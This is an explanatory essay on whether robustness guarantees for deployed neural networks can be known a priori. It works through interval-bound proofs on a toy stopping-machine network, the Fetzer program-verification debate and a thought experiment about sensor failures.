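# Can a verified robustness guarantee for a deployed neural network be known purely a priori?

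## What a robustness guarantee says and what "a priori" means

In formal verification, computer scientists try to prove mathematically that a neural network gives acceptable answers on every input in a given range. Such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas testing checks the network's answers only on the inputs that are run. Much of the interest in these proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies after someone has altered them slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of verification methods, reprints a dashboard-camera image in which changing a single pixel to green switches the network's answer from red traffic light to green. A robustness guarantee is an assurance that no alteration up to a stated size will change the network's answer.

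People who buy or license a machine want this assurance about a particular computer running a particular network. The proof, however, is mathematical, and mathematics is the standard example of a priori knowledge, which does not rest on observation. If the assurance about the machine had the same standing as the proof, someone could know that the device will answer correctly without ever inspecting it or the place where it works. Judging whether this is possible requires exact definitions of "robustness guarantee" and "a priori".

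### The network and the property

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns a score for each possible label; the label with the highest score is its answer. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights by adjusting them on labelled examples. After training, the network is a mathematical function, which Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write as f(x; θ), where θ stands for the weights, a list of constant real numbers. This network function is distinct from the deployed network, which is the physical device and software that run the network in use.

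The property that verifiers most often try to prove is local robustness. Fix one input x* and a distance e. Let m(x), the margin, be the score of the label that x* receives minus the highest score of any other label. The network function is locally robust at x* within e if

for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ e, m(x) > 0.

The bars stand for whichever measure of distance is chosen. The simplest is the largest change in any single input number, and under that measure the inputs within e of x* form a box.

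Definitions of robustness differ in small ways that matter. Szász and colleagues require only that the margin be at least zero, so a tie counts as safe. They also require only that every input near x* receive the label the network gives x*, whereas Kwiatkowska and Zhang require the true label of x*. A network that misclassifies x* can therefore be robust there under Szász and colleagues' definition, but not under Kwiatkowska and Zhang's. Applying the latter requires knowing the true label, which no calculation can supply for a photograph of a traffic light.

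### A proof by interval bounds

A network small enough to work by hand will serve as the running example. A machine has to decide whether to stop. It receives two numbers: x1, the strength of the echo from an obstacle, and x2, the level of background clutter. Its network computes a single score,

s = 2 ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2),

and the machine stops if s is above 0 and drives on otherwise. With only two labels, the margin for "stop" is simply s. At the input x* = (1.0, 0.5) the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the machine stops.

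Now suppose each reading may be off by as much as 0.2. Interval arithmetic, the most basic of the verification methods, replaces each number by a range and pushes the ranges through the network one operation at a time:

1. The echo x1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the clutter x2 between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
3. Doubling the first gives a range from 1.6 to 2.4.
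4. The smallest possible difference pairs the smallest first term with the largest second term, 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. The largest is 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.1.

The score is therefore at least 0.9 everywhere in the box, so all of its infinitely many inputs are labelled "stop". The same steps with e in place of 0.2 give a lower bound of 2(1 − e) − (0.5 + e), or 1.5 − 3e, which is positive for every e below 0.5. At e = 0.5 the box includes the input (0.5, 1.0), which has a score of exactly 0, and the machine drives on for that input.

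Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the term "maximal safe radius" for the distance at which the label first changes. A certified radius is any distance within which someone has proved that the label stays constant, and it may be much smaller than the maximal safe radius. Both radii depend on how distance is measured. With ordinary straight-line distance instead of the box, the nearest input that scores 0 is (0.4, 0.8), about 0.67 away.

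A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. Given a network function and a property, it returns true, false or unknown. It is sound if every property for which it returns true holds, and complete if it returns true for every property that holds. (Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition of completeness also requires that it never return unknown.) Soundness is what matters for a guarantee, but neither is much use alone. A program that always returned unknown would be sound. Szász and colleagues point out that a program that searched for a counterexample and returned true whenever it failed to find one would be complete in the first sense, because it would never find a counterexample to a property that holds.

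Interval arithmetic is sound, but it is incomplete because it does not track how quantities depend on one another. For example, the score ReLU(x1) − 0.9 ReLU(x1) on the same range of echoes equals 0.1 x1, so it is always positive. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and returns a lower bound of 0.8 − 1.08 = −0.28, so the verifier has to report "unknown". In a slightly larger network that Kwiatkowska and Zhang use as an illustration, two inputs a and b each range from −1 to 1, and one internal quantity is ReLU(a + b) + 3 ReLU(a − b). Plain intervals give an upper bound of 8. Their method, which tracks linear relations to a and b, gives 7. The true maximum is 6, since a + b and a − b cannot both be large. Both bounds are correct, and 7 was tight enough for the proof they wanted.

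Exact methods avoid the looseness but can be slow. They encode the network and the negation of the desired property as constraints, then use a solver to search for an input that satisfies them all. If no such input exists, the property holds. Each ReLU whose input may be positive or negative has two states, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially.

Verifiers run on computers with limited precision, and a number such as 0.7 has no exact binary form. A verifier can account for this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval it returns still contains the exact value. This keeps the theorem about the network function valid, but it does not establish what Szász and colleagues call practical soundness, which concerns the outputs that the deployed network can produce.

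### What "a priori" means

A person knows something a priori when their justification for believing it does not rest on observation, and empirically, or a posteriori, when it rests at least partly on observation or measurement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* gives "seven plus five equals twelve" as an example of the first and "it is raining" as an example of the second. Observation has to include more than the use of one's own senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* explains that if only sense experience counted, a belief accepted on a teacher's word, such as that the earth is the third planet from the sun, would be a priori. So an engineer who has never touched a chip but trusts the manufacturer's test report has empirical grounds for her beliefs about it.

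All knowledge requires some experience, if only that of learning a language. In an often-cited sentence from *Transcendental Idealism*, a reprint of the introduction to his *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant wrote that although all our knowledge begins with experience, it does not follow that it all arises out of experience. Present-day philosophers distinguish the experience someone needs to understand a statement from any further experience needed to find out whether it is true. For example, a person must have seen colours to understand "nothing is red all over and green all over at once", but does not then need to inspect objects to find out whether it is true.

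A network gets its weights from training on labelled examples, most of which record things that somebody observed. Those observations explain why the weights are what they are, but they play no part in the proof that a function with weights 2 and −1 scores at least 0.9 on the box. Someone who had the two numbers and no idea where they came from could check every step. Whether knowledge is a priori depends on the source of its justification, not on the source of the belief. For example, an engineer may first suspect that a network is robust from watching it run, and afterwards prove it. Casullo reads Kant in the same way in the encyclopedia entry *knowledge, a priori*.

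Being knowable a priori is easy to confuse with being necessary. A necessary truth, such as the theorem about the two-input network, could not have been otherwise. It is contingent that a certain chip computes s, since someone might have wired it differently, but this alone does not show that every claim about the chip is empirical. Saul Kripke argued that some contingent truths can be known a priori, using the standard metre bar in Paris as his example. The bar might have had another length, say in great heat, yet whoever uses it to define the metre knows without measuring it that it is one metre long. "Water is H₂O" seems to be the reverse case, a necessary truth that only chemistry could establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers reply to the first case that all one knows a priori is that whichever bar people chose as the standard is a metre long,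 and that one needs observation to know they chose this one. Until this dispute is settled, the contingency of a statement about a device does not settle how anyone could come to know it, and each such statement needs its own argument.

A priori justification is not the same as certainty. Someone who adds up figures in her head for a tax return has a priori justification for the total, but loses it if a calculator shows a different one. Some philosophers, including Hilary Putnam and Philip Kitcher, preferred a stricter definition, on which no experience could overturn a priori justification. Casullo argues that this cannot be right if one person can know a sum both from a textbook and by working it out. A second textbook may print a different answer, so experience can supply evidence against the sum, but the stricter definition rules out such evidence for anyone who could have worked it out.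 Defining a priori justification by its source alone avoids this problem. On that definition, practical certainty does not make justification a priori either. Ten years of faultless service may leave no practical doubt about a device, but the grounds for confidence are still empirical.

The word "purely" carries more weight than it seems to. Kant imagined a man who undermines the foundations of his own house. People say he could have known a priori that it would fall, meaning that he did not have to wait and see. But he could not have known it wholly a priori, because he had to learn from experience that bodies are heavy and fall when their supports go. Many engineering guarantees have this form. They come before the event, by deduction, from premises that somebody once had to observe. Knowledge in advance is therefore not yet a priori knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy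 records the usual convention that an argument with both a priori and empirical premises counts as a posteriori. A purely a priori guarantee is one in which no premise anywhere in the argument needs observation as evidence. (Kant's own use of "pure" was narrower still. He denied the title to "every change has a cause", on the ground that the concept of change comes from experience. By that standard any sentence with the word "brake" in it fails immediately, which would make the question too easy.)

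Some philosophers reject the distinction or doubt its use. W. V. Quine held that observation tests mathematics along with the scientific theories it belongs to. If he was right, the interval proof above is empirical, and a purely a priori guarantee is impossible for reasons unrelated to neural networks. Dogramaci, in *Apriority*, treats mathematics and logic as the core cases, so the notion has little interest if they are not a priori. The question about deployed networks is worth asking only if we assume that mathematics and logic are a priori.

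### From the theorem to the deployed network

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the a priori truth that two plus two is four with a similar-looking empirical claim, that two quarts of water and two quarts of carbon tetrachloride make four quarts of liquid. The empirical claim is false because the molecules pack together, leaving less than four quarts. The arithmetic is still true, since it doesn't describe how liquids behave, and anyone who applies it to them adds a premise about mixing. Applying a robustness theorem to a machine also adds premises, and more of them.

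B is the box of inputs around (1.0, 0.5). The guarantee has to cover a set of occasions, such as every time an obstacle stands in the machine's path. A realistic guarantee would join many boxes, but one is enough to show the form of the argument, which has five parts.

1. The theorem: for every x in B, s(x) is above 0.
2. The implementation premise: on each occasion the device commands a stop exactly when s(x) is above 0, where x is the input that reaches it.
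3. The input premise: on each occasion the input that reaches the device lies in B.
4. The specification premise: on each occasion that produces an input in B, "stop" is the correct command, provided that the sensors, the machine and its environment behave as the designers modelled them.
5. The surroundings premise: the sensors, the machine and its environment do behave in that way.

The theorem and the premises together imply that the deployed network will behave correctly. On each of the occasions, the reading lies in B by the input premise. Its score is therefore above 0 by the theorem, and the device commands a stop by the implementation premise. That command is correct by the specification premise if the surroundings are as modelled, which they are by the surroundings premise. If the theorem or any one of the premises is removed, the conclusion no longer follows.

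Each linking premise can also be false while the theorem remains true. The implementation premise is about hardware and software, which do not work with exact real numbers. Szász and colleagues give the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 in one common number format and as 1 in a more precise one. In the two-input network, such rounding errors are tiny compared with a margin of 0.9, but the effect of a memory fault may not be. In the usual 32-bit format, the numbers 2 and 0 differ in a single bit. If that bit flips in the stored weight, the device computes 0 − ReLU(x2), which is −0.5 at x*, and the machine drives into the obstacle. The theorem is still true, because it is about the function with weight 2.

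If heavy rain raises the clutter to 1.9 while the echo stays at 0.9, the score is 1.8 − 1.9 = −0.1. The input premise fails because this input lies outside B. This does not contradict the theorem, which is the conditional that if an input lies in B, then its score is positive. The theorem does not imply that any input in B will occur, or that inputs outside B will not.

The specification can fail even when nothing in the machine is faulty. Suppose the obstacle is a gate that opens as vehicles approach, and the machine is on a railway crossing when the echo arrives. The reading is in B, and the device computes s correctly and commands a stop, but stopping there is wrong. The surroundings can also cause a failure. If there is oil on the floor, the machine may brake and slide into an obstacle it could have steered around, because the designers assumed a dry floor when they decided that "stop"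 was the right answer. The boundaries between the premises are a little arbitrary. A dirty sensor could be counted under inputs or surroundings, and the argument is the same as long as it is included somewhere.

Part of this chain is familiar from ordinary software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a series of levels from intention through specification, algorithm, program and machine code to physical execution. Each level sets the standard of correctness for the one below. A program can fail to meet its specification, a machine can fail to carry out its program, and a specification can poorly capture what the client had in mind. The specification premise belongs near the top of the series and the implementation premise near the bottom, where the dispute over program proofs also arose. The inputs and the surroundings have no level because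 the series ends with the running machine.

The conclusion follows from the five parts by logic alone, and such reasoning passes a priori justification from premises to conclusion, as Dogramaci describes. Anyone can therefore know a priori that if the four linking premises hold, the deployed network behaves correctly. Whether anyone can know a priori that it does behave correctly depends on whether all four premises can be known without observation.

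That question is about what is possible, so the fact that engineers test their chips and survey their sites doesn't answer it. A belief can have two independent supports. In Casullo's example, someone remembers leaving his wallet on the kitchen table and then sees it there. Empirical support for a premise therefore doesn't show that the premise has no other support. To show that a guarantee cannot be purely a priori, one has to find a step in its justification that requires observation, and also show that no other argument reaches the same conclusion without that step.

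## The argument that proofs concern models and machines are physical

Decades ago, critics of program verification claimed to have found such a step for all computer programs. Program verification means proving that a program does what it should. McCarthy (1989) recounts in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had each shown how to verify a small program, Turing as early as 1948. By the 1980s the field cost millions of dollars a year. The philosopher Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that verification could not deliver what its supporters wanted, even in theory, because proofs are about abstract objects and computers are physical. If his argument works for ordinary programs, it works equally well for neural networks.

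### Hoare's claim

The optimistic side of the dispute goes back to 1969, when Hoare called programming an exact science in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. He wrote that people can, in principle, work out all of a program's properties and all the consequences of executing it "in any given environment" from its text by deduction alone.

To support the claim, he gave axioms and rules for deriving statements of the form P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. His example was a program that divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y and counting the subtractions. In twelve lines he proved that when the program finishes, the remainder r is less than y, and x equals r plus y times the quotient. The proof does not show that the program finishes, and if y is 0, it runs for ever. The interval proof about the stopping machine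 has the same form, where P is "the input lies in the box", Q is the calculation of s, and R is "s is at least 0.9".

Hoare knew that computer arithmetic differs from school arithmetic. Suppose a computer can store only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has to add 2 and 2. One design halts without an answer, another returns 3, the largest number it can store, and a third wraps round to 0. A proof that depends on what happens in such cases needs an extra axiom about overflow, and its conclusion may not hold on a machine that violates that axiom. Hoare thought that people might even be able to deduce whether a machine satisfies the axioms, starting from further axioms about its circuits. But once they had proved the program, the compiler (which translates it into machine code) and the hardware correct, they could still predict the results only "with a confidence limited only by the reliability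 of the electronics". People learn how reliable electronics are by testing them, so even in the field's founding paper, confidence in the results depended partly on observation.

Later quotations made Hoare's claim sound stronger than it was. In 1989 the logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quoted Hoare's opening sentence without the words "in any given environment", having copied it from Fetzer's article without checking the original. When the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to complain, Barwise admitted the mistake but replied that Hoare's meaning is unclear even with the missing words, because computer scientists use "environment" both for the physical setting in which a program runs and for a mathematical object that represents part of that setting.

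Hoare's claim is plausible on the mathematical reading, which says that if the environment is described in axioms, the consequences follow. On the physical reading it is false of the stopping machine, since nobody can find out from the formula for s whether it is raining on the sensor. The word "given" also matters, because somebody has to describe the environment before a deduction can use it, and it is hard to see how anyone could describe an actual street without looking.

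Hoare himself seems to have had doubts. Dudley pointed out that in a 1986 article Hoare called computers mathematical machines and programs mathematical expressions, then added that all the actual evidence was against these principles.

### The social objection

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made a different argument against verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because their colleagues read the proof, retell it, use it and generalise it. In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider its result only after a third group produced another proof supporting the Americans. De Millo and colleagues thought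 nobody would scrutinise a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program in this way, and concluded that such verifications could never earn anyone's trust.

If they were right, the obstacle is mostly that the proofs are boring to read, and a sufficiently patient reader or a proof-checking program would remove it (though whether a proof that only a computer has checked gives a priori knowledge is a separate question). Two of their other remarks matter more here. The first, which raises a worry about the specification premise, is that people start with an informal idea of what a program should do, while the program is formal, so somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other. The second is that nobody can logically deduce that bridges stand or that airplanes fly. They did not develop this thought, but it is close to the one Fetzer turned into an argument.

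### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer agreed that verification was bound to fail, but he thought De Millo and colleagues had given the wrong reason. He blamed an ambiguity in the word "program". It can mean an algorithm, which is an abstract structure like the formula 2 ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2), or it can mean something in a computer's memory that causes things to happen, like the pattern of electric charge that makes a particular chip compute that formula. His argument runs as follows.

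1. The purpose of verification is to guarantee, by mathematical proof, how a program will perform when a machine runs it.
2. Mathematical proof is conclusive only about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
3. A program that a machine can run is part of a physical system of causes. People learn about such systems from experience, which never supports a conclusion conclusively.
4. Verification therefore cannot achieve its purpose.

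Fetzer also drew a practical conclusion, which three of his critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, summarised as the view that there is little to gain and much to lose from trying to guarantee reliability when no guarantee is available. He accepted their summary of his whole position as fair, provided readers took the premise about the purpose of verification as a report of what supporters of verification believed.

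The premise about physical systems combines two claims, that knowledge of machines comes from experience and that it is never conclusive. Fetzer needed the second because he was attacking a conclusive guarantee. Whether a guarantee can be purely a priori depends on the first. Certainty and apriority do not always go together, so a reply can refute Fetzer on certainty without refuting his claim about experience, as several do.

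### Replies about the purpose of verification

Many critics denied that anyone held the aim Fetzer attacked. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), a letter from ten verification researchers, called that aim a straw man and complained that Fetzer had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee about execution on hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had expressed the idea, even if they had not used the phrase. The ten researchers have the better case on Hoare's 1969 paper because of what he wrote about the electronics, although the paper's first sentence does invite Fetzer's reading.

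The ten researchers also pointed out that verification had extended beyond programs in high-level languages to compilers, operating systems and even hardware. Fetzer replied that compilers and hardware, in the sense of things that actually run, are physical systems too. He distinguished "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to causal systems, from "relative" verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive. He was right that a proof about circuits does not remove the problem, because the proof starts from a description of the circuits and someone still has to find out whether the silicon matches it.

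Bevier, Smith and Young openly gave up the aim of certainty. They treated verification as a physical science that aims to make highly accurate predictions about programs running on computers. This is a sensible account of what verifiers do, and it answers Fetzer's practical moral, since people do physics without mathematical certainty. It also means that conclusions about a running program are empirical, like those of any physical science.

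The computer scientist Paulson gives a more recent reply in a 2025 blog post, *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He holds that theorems are about mathematical models of the world, and that we can use the models to make predictions and then check them. He writes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification allows us to abandon testing. To show that verifiers don't think this, he asked a colleague what people still test in seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions are fully verified. The list includes code that the proof takes as an assumption, configurations outside the proof, timing, behaviour in combination with other software, and whether the interface is what its designers intended. Most of these items correspond to a linking premise. Hoare's *Retrospective* (2009) takes a similar position and holds engineers responsible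 for using every practicable method that suits the project.

Paulson also explains why testing cannot replace proof. After a short drive, an experienced motorist can predict how a car will behave on a steep hill or in bad weather. A computer is more like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The classifier that sees a traffic light as green when one pixel changes fails in this way. So there is good reason to want both proofs and tests.

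This is a convincing defence of working verifiers. But anyone who had a purely a priori guarantee could stop testing, at least for the property it covered. The people Paulson allows Fetzer to refute are therefore those who think such guarantees are possible.

Avra Cohn, Paulson's colleague at Cambridge, made a narrower complaint in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). Paulson prefers her paper to Fetzer's because she avoided philosophy and criticised misleading claims that exaggerated what people had verified. She had worked on proofs about a microprocessor called Viper. These proofs concerned a model of the chip, as the title of one of her reports, *Correctness Properties of the Viper Block Model*, makes clear. A buyer who hears that "the chip" has been proved correct may think the proof covers the physical chip.

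### Whether a proof can reach a physical machine

Some replies to Fetzer addressed the gap between physical devices and their mathematical models. An AND gate, for example, is a circuit that should give a high output only when both inputs are high, and it corresponds to a simple function in logic. Bevier, Smith and Young conceded that physical gates do not always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but held that the difference is small enough to make Fetzer's objections inconsequential. They wrote that denying any relation between the two would mean denying that mathematics can usefully model anything, which would make physical science impossible.

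This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that theorems have no bearing on machines, but it does not show that people can know what a gate will do without observation. Engineers know that the gap between model and machine is small because they have measured gates, and no matter how small a gap is, closing it can still require measurement.

John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the journal's editor asked to put the dispute in perspective, blamed both sides. According to Barwise, they thought that verifiers had oversold verification, and that Fetzer had confused the reasons why something is so with the typically weaker reasons people have for believing it. A proof is evidence that a program will execute correctly, because it excludes certain kinds of error, but it does not explain why the program will do so. The hypothesis that a program will execute correctly can be falsified but not proved.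 This seems right, but it leaves open how much a proof is worth as evidence when nobody has looked at the machine.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, gives a short argument that Fetzer's conclusion is false as stated. Verifying a program, Ladkin points out, means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a logical truth, one step of logic proves that a real program on real hardware satisfies it. For example, the stopping machine satisfies the specification "whenever an obstacle appears, the machine stops or does not stop" whatever the state of its chip, and anyone can know this a priori.

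Ladkin's example refutes the claim that no proof can ever be conclusive about a physical system, because its specification allows every possible behaviour. But a robustness guarantee for a deployed network, like any guarantee of practical value, has to exclude some things that the device could physically do, such as driving on when the input is (1.0, 0.5). Fetzer should therefore make the narrower claim that no proof alone can establish that a machine will not do something it physically could do.

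The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, in *A Vindication of Program Verification* (2015), charges that Fetzer's position is self-refuting. He compares Fetzer to someone who uses a rule of inference to argue that the same rule is invalid. On one reading, the charge is that brains are physical too, so if relying on a physical process makes a conclusion empirical and uncertain, every conclusion anyone reaches by thinking is empirical and uncertain, including Fetzer's.

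The charge has some force against a careless version of the argument, which says that any dependence on physical causes spoils a proof. But an engineer can depend on something without using it as a premise. She needs a working brain to follow the interval proof, yet no line of the proof is about her brain. The guarantee about the stopping machine does include a premise about a physical object, since the implementation premise is about the chip. Someone who doubts that premise wants a reason to believe it, and telling him that his own brain is physical doesn't give him one.

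### Models of the machine and models of the world

Barwise thought that both sides were dealing with the old puzzle of how mathematics can apply to the world at all. He described two ways to apply it. People can state axioms that seem true of some things and deduce consequences, or they can build a mathematical model of the things and prove theorems about the model. Either way, their conclusions are conditional. They are true of the world if the axioms are true or the model fits closely enough, and usually neither condition can be proved mathematically.

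Barwise used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with what it represents. He thought the confusion harmless, even helpful, while a mathematician is looking for a proof, but once the proof is finished, she has to remember that she was dealing with a model. Barwise found that some verifiers forgot this. He thought Fetzer avoided the fallacy about computers but committed it about proofs, by identifying them with formal derivations. These are lists of formulas that follow fixed rules, and they are themselves a mathematical model of what mathematicians do. For example, mathematicians often prove one case and add that the others follow by symmetry. The reasoning is sound, but Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule for it.

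Unlike Fetzer, Barwise was optimistic about the gap. He thought that models of computers are better than average, because people have built the machines and understand them, and he allowed that someone in this position may be reasonably certain that the model fits. A maker's understanding still depends on observation, because it draws on what she and others have learned about silicon, and she needs evidence that the factory made what she designed. Barwise wrote that applied mathematics may not guarantee knowledge of the physical world, but can give "the next best thing", justified true belief. He seems to have reserved "knowledge" for what is certain. Without that restriction, his account allows for a good deal of knowledge about computers, though that knowledge is partly empirical.

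Treating the function s as a specification for the chip, rather than as a model of it, settles which to correct if the two disagree, but an engineer still has to find out whether they do. The *Philosophy of Computer Science* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Raymond Turner's distinction between models and specifications. When a model and a system disagree, people correct the model, but when a specification and a system disagree, they correct the system. So if s is the specification and a flipped bit changes the chip's output, the chip is wrong and the function is not.

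Barwise's other distinction separates program correctness from what he calls computer system correctness. A program is correct if it carries out the intended algorithm when it runs on a machine. A computer system is correct if it does the intended job in the world, and showing that it will requires a model of its surroundings and users as well as of the computer. Barwise thought this was much harder. A good model of a user may have to include her beliefs about the program and whether she can handle a mouse quickly, and he considered the solar system far easier to model. He wrote that many "bugs" in programs that reach general use come from a failure to anticipate some situation or use, rather than from programming errors.

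Here Barwise was drawing on Brian Cantwell Smith, whose essay *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) came out three years before Fetzer's article. Smith argued that every program deals with the world through a model, and that models leave things out. A correctness proof compares a program with a specification that also relies on such a model, but it does not compare the model with the world. His example was an early-warning system that mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. Nobody had considered the moon when specifying how the system should behave. Rapaport's bibliography of the dispute, *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), refers readers to later cases of the same kind with worse consequences.

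Smith's point applies well to neural networks because a classifier receives so little information about the world. The stopping machine receives only two numbers. If a wall and a low moon produced the same two numbers, they would be the same input, and no theorem about the function s could be used to distinguish them.

By 1990 the two sides disagreed less than the tone of their letters suggests. Dudley wrote that essentially everyone agreed that there is no strict mathematical proof that a physical computer will execute a program correctly. In an online exchange, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which was all that Barwise and most of the verifiers wanted. They still disagreed about whether the gap between model and machine made verification a poor use of resources, and about who had claimed what.

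### Two cities

The parties' agreement does not show that their shared claim is true, so the claim should be tested on a case. A manufacturer ships one copy of the stopping machine to each of two cities. The copies have the same weights, the same hardware in good working order, and the same proof that s is at least 0.9 on the box around (1.0, 0.5). In each city an obstacle stands in the machine's path, and a clean sensor would read (1.0, 0.5).

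In the first city the sensor is clean, so the score is 1.5 and the machine stops. In the second city dirt on the sensor weakens the echo and adds clutter, so the reading is (0.4, 1.1). The score is then 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3, and the machine does not stop.

An engineer at head office has the weights, the proof and unlimited time to think, but no observations from either city. She can work out the same things a priori about both machines. Yet "the machine will stop for this obstacle" is true in the first city and false in the second, so her a priori evidence does not entail that claim. In Barwise's terms, the program is correct in both cities, but the computer system is correct only in the first.

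The example also works without dirt on the sensor. The second machine would still fail to stop if its sensor were clean but a bit in its memory had flipped. If it stood on the railway crossing, both machines would stop, but only the first would be right to do so. For each linking premise, there is a pair of cities in which the engineer has the same a priori evidence but only one of the machines behaves correctly.

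The manufacturer might reply that the guarantee covered only readings inside the box. That guarantee is true in both cities, and the engineer can know it a priori if it is about the function s. But it is conditional, and it does not protect the person standing in front of the second machine.

### The objection from fallible warrant

So far the example shows only that the engineer's evidence does not entail her conclusion. A serious objection to relying heavily on this is that even a priori justification can be fallible, as the wrongly added tax return shows. The engineer may be justified in trusting both machines. She would then be right about the first, and might even have knowledge about it, but unlucky about the second.

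The objection is stronger because we don't require empirical evidence to entail its conclusions. Suppose a technician inspects both sensors on Monday and finds them clean, but dirt falls on the second one overnight. On Tuesday she has the same evidence about the two cities, although only one of the machines will stop. Most people would still say she had good reason to trust both. If having the same evidence in a good case and a bad case meant having no justification in either, we would lose almost all empirical knowledge as well as the a priori guarantee.

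This is a good objection to any argument that relies on entailment alone, and Fetzer's emphasis on conclusive proof exposes him to it. But the engineer is in a worse position than the technician for a different reason. Monday's inspection makes it more likely that the sensors are clean on Tuesday. The proof has no such effect, and a little probability shows why this matters. Let p be the probability that the reading lies in the box, and r the probability that the machine stops when the reading lies outside it. If the chip works, the probability that the machine stops is

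p × 1 + (1 − p) × r.

The proof justifies the 1. Suppose that r is 0.4. If p is 0.99, the machine stops with probability 0.994. If testing alone had left a 2% chance of a wrong answer inside the box, that probability would be about 0.974, so the proof is worth having, as Dobson and Randell's account of proof as evidence suggests. But if p is 0.5, the probability of stopping falls to 0.7, and if p is 0.1, it falls to 0.46. The proof cannot help the engineer choose between these values of p, because the theorem is true whether the sensor is clean or dirty.

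She might try to assign p a value without evidence, by treating the alternatives as equally likely. If the alternatives are "clean" and "dirty", p is a half and the machine stops with probability 0.7. If they are "clean", "dusty" and "wet", p is a third and the machine stops with probability 0.6. The result depends on how she lists the possibilities, and neither probability is close to a guarantee.

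The comparison with the tax return also fails. Someone who gets a sum wrong can find her mistake by reasoning more carefully, but the engineer has made no mistake in the proof, and she could recheck it for a year without discovering the dirt. It wouldn't help her if the rules for learning from experience were a priori, as some philosophers hold. Even if she knew a priori that a sensor that was clean at a thousand inspections will probably be clean at the next, she could infer nothing from that rule about the sensor in the second city until somebody had carried out the inspections.

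One more defence drops the demand for evidence by appealing to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say why. If nearly all sensors are clean and the engineer trusts every machine that comes with a proof, most of her beliefs about such machines will be true, even though she has observed nothing. The defence would conclude that she knows a priori that the first machine will stop. By the same reasoning, a man who assumes that every shop is open, in a town where nearly all of them are, knows a priori that the bakery is open, which hardly anyone would accept. A reliabilist can avoid this result by counting only certain processes as sources of a priori justification, most naturally reasoning and the understanding of concepts. Those processes are enough to give the engineer the theorem about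 s, but they give her no belief about whether the sensor is clean.

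## Whether a theorem proved by a computer is known a priori

In the example of the two cities, the engineer knew the theorem about s a priori because she could follow the interval proof herself. Nobody can follow such a proof for a network with millions of weights. Instead, a verifier runs for minutes or hours, and the engineer believes the theorem because she sees "true" on the screen. If that makes her knowledge empirical, the guarantee for a large network is not purely a priori, even setting aside questions about the device.

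### A proof that a small program can check

We can write the proof for the stopping machine more compactly. Both inputs are positive everywhere in the box around (1.0, 0.5), so the score there is 2x1 − x2. In the box, x1 ≥ 0.8 and −x2 ≥ −0.7. Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 2x1 − x2 ≥ 0.9, which is the theorem. A reader needs only the multipliers, 2 and 1, to repeat the proof, regardless of how anyone found them.

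Farkas' lemma shows that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier, which is never negative, and adding the results gives a contradiction. Here the set contains the two inequalities from the box and the supposition that the score is 0 or less. With the multipliers above, they add up to 0 ≥ 0.9.

A ReLU network becomes linear once we know which of its ReLUs receive positive inputs, so a proof can check each possibility separately. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's illustration uses the quantity q = ReLU(a + b) + 3 ReLU(a − b), where a and b each range from −1 to 1. Checking four cases is enough to prove that the maximum of q is 6, whereas the interval and linear methods gave looser bounds.

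| Case | q equals | What to add up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b ≥ 0 and a − b ≥ 0 | 4a − 2b | 6 times (a ≤ 1), 2 times (0 ≤ a + b) | q ≤ 6 |
| a + b ≥ 0 and a − b ≤ 0 | a + b | 1 times (a ≤ 1), 1 times (b ≤ 1) | q ≤ 2 |
| a + b ≤ 0 and a − b ≥ 0 | 3a − 3b | 3 times (a ≤ 1), 3 times (−b ≤ 1) | q ≤ 6 |
| a + b ≤ 0 and a − b ≤ 0 | 0 | nothing | q = 0 |

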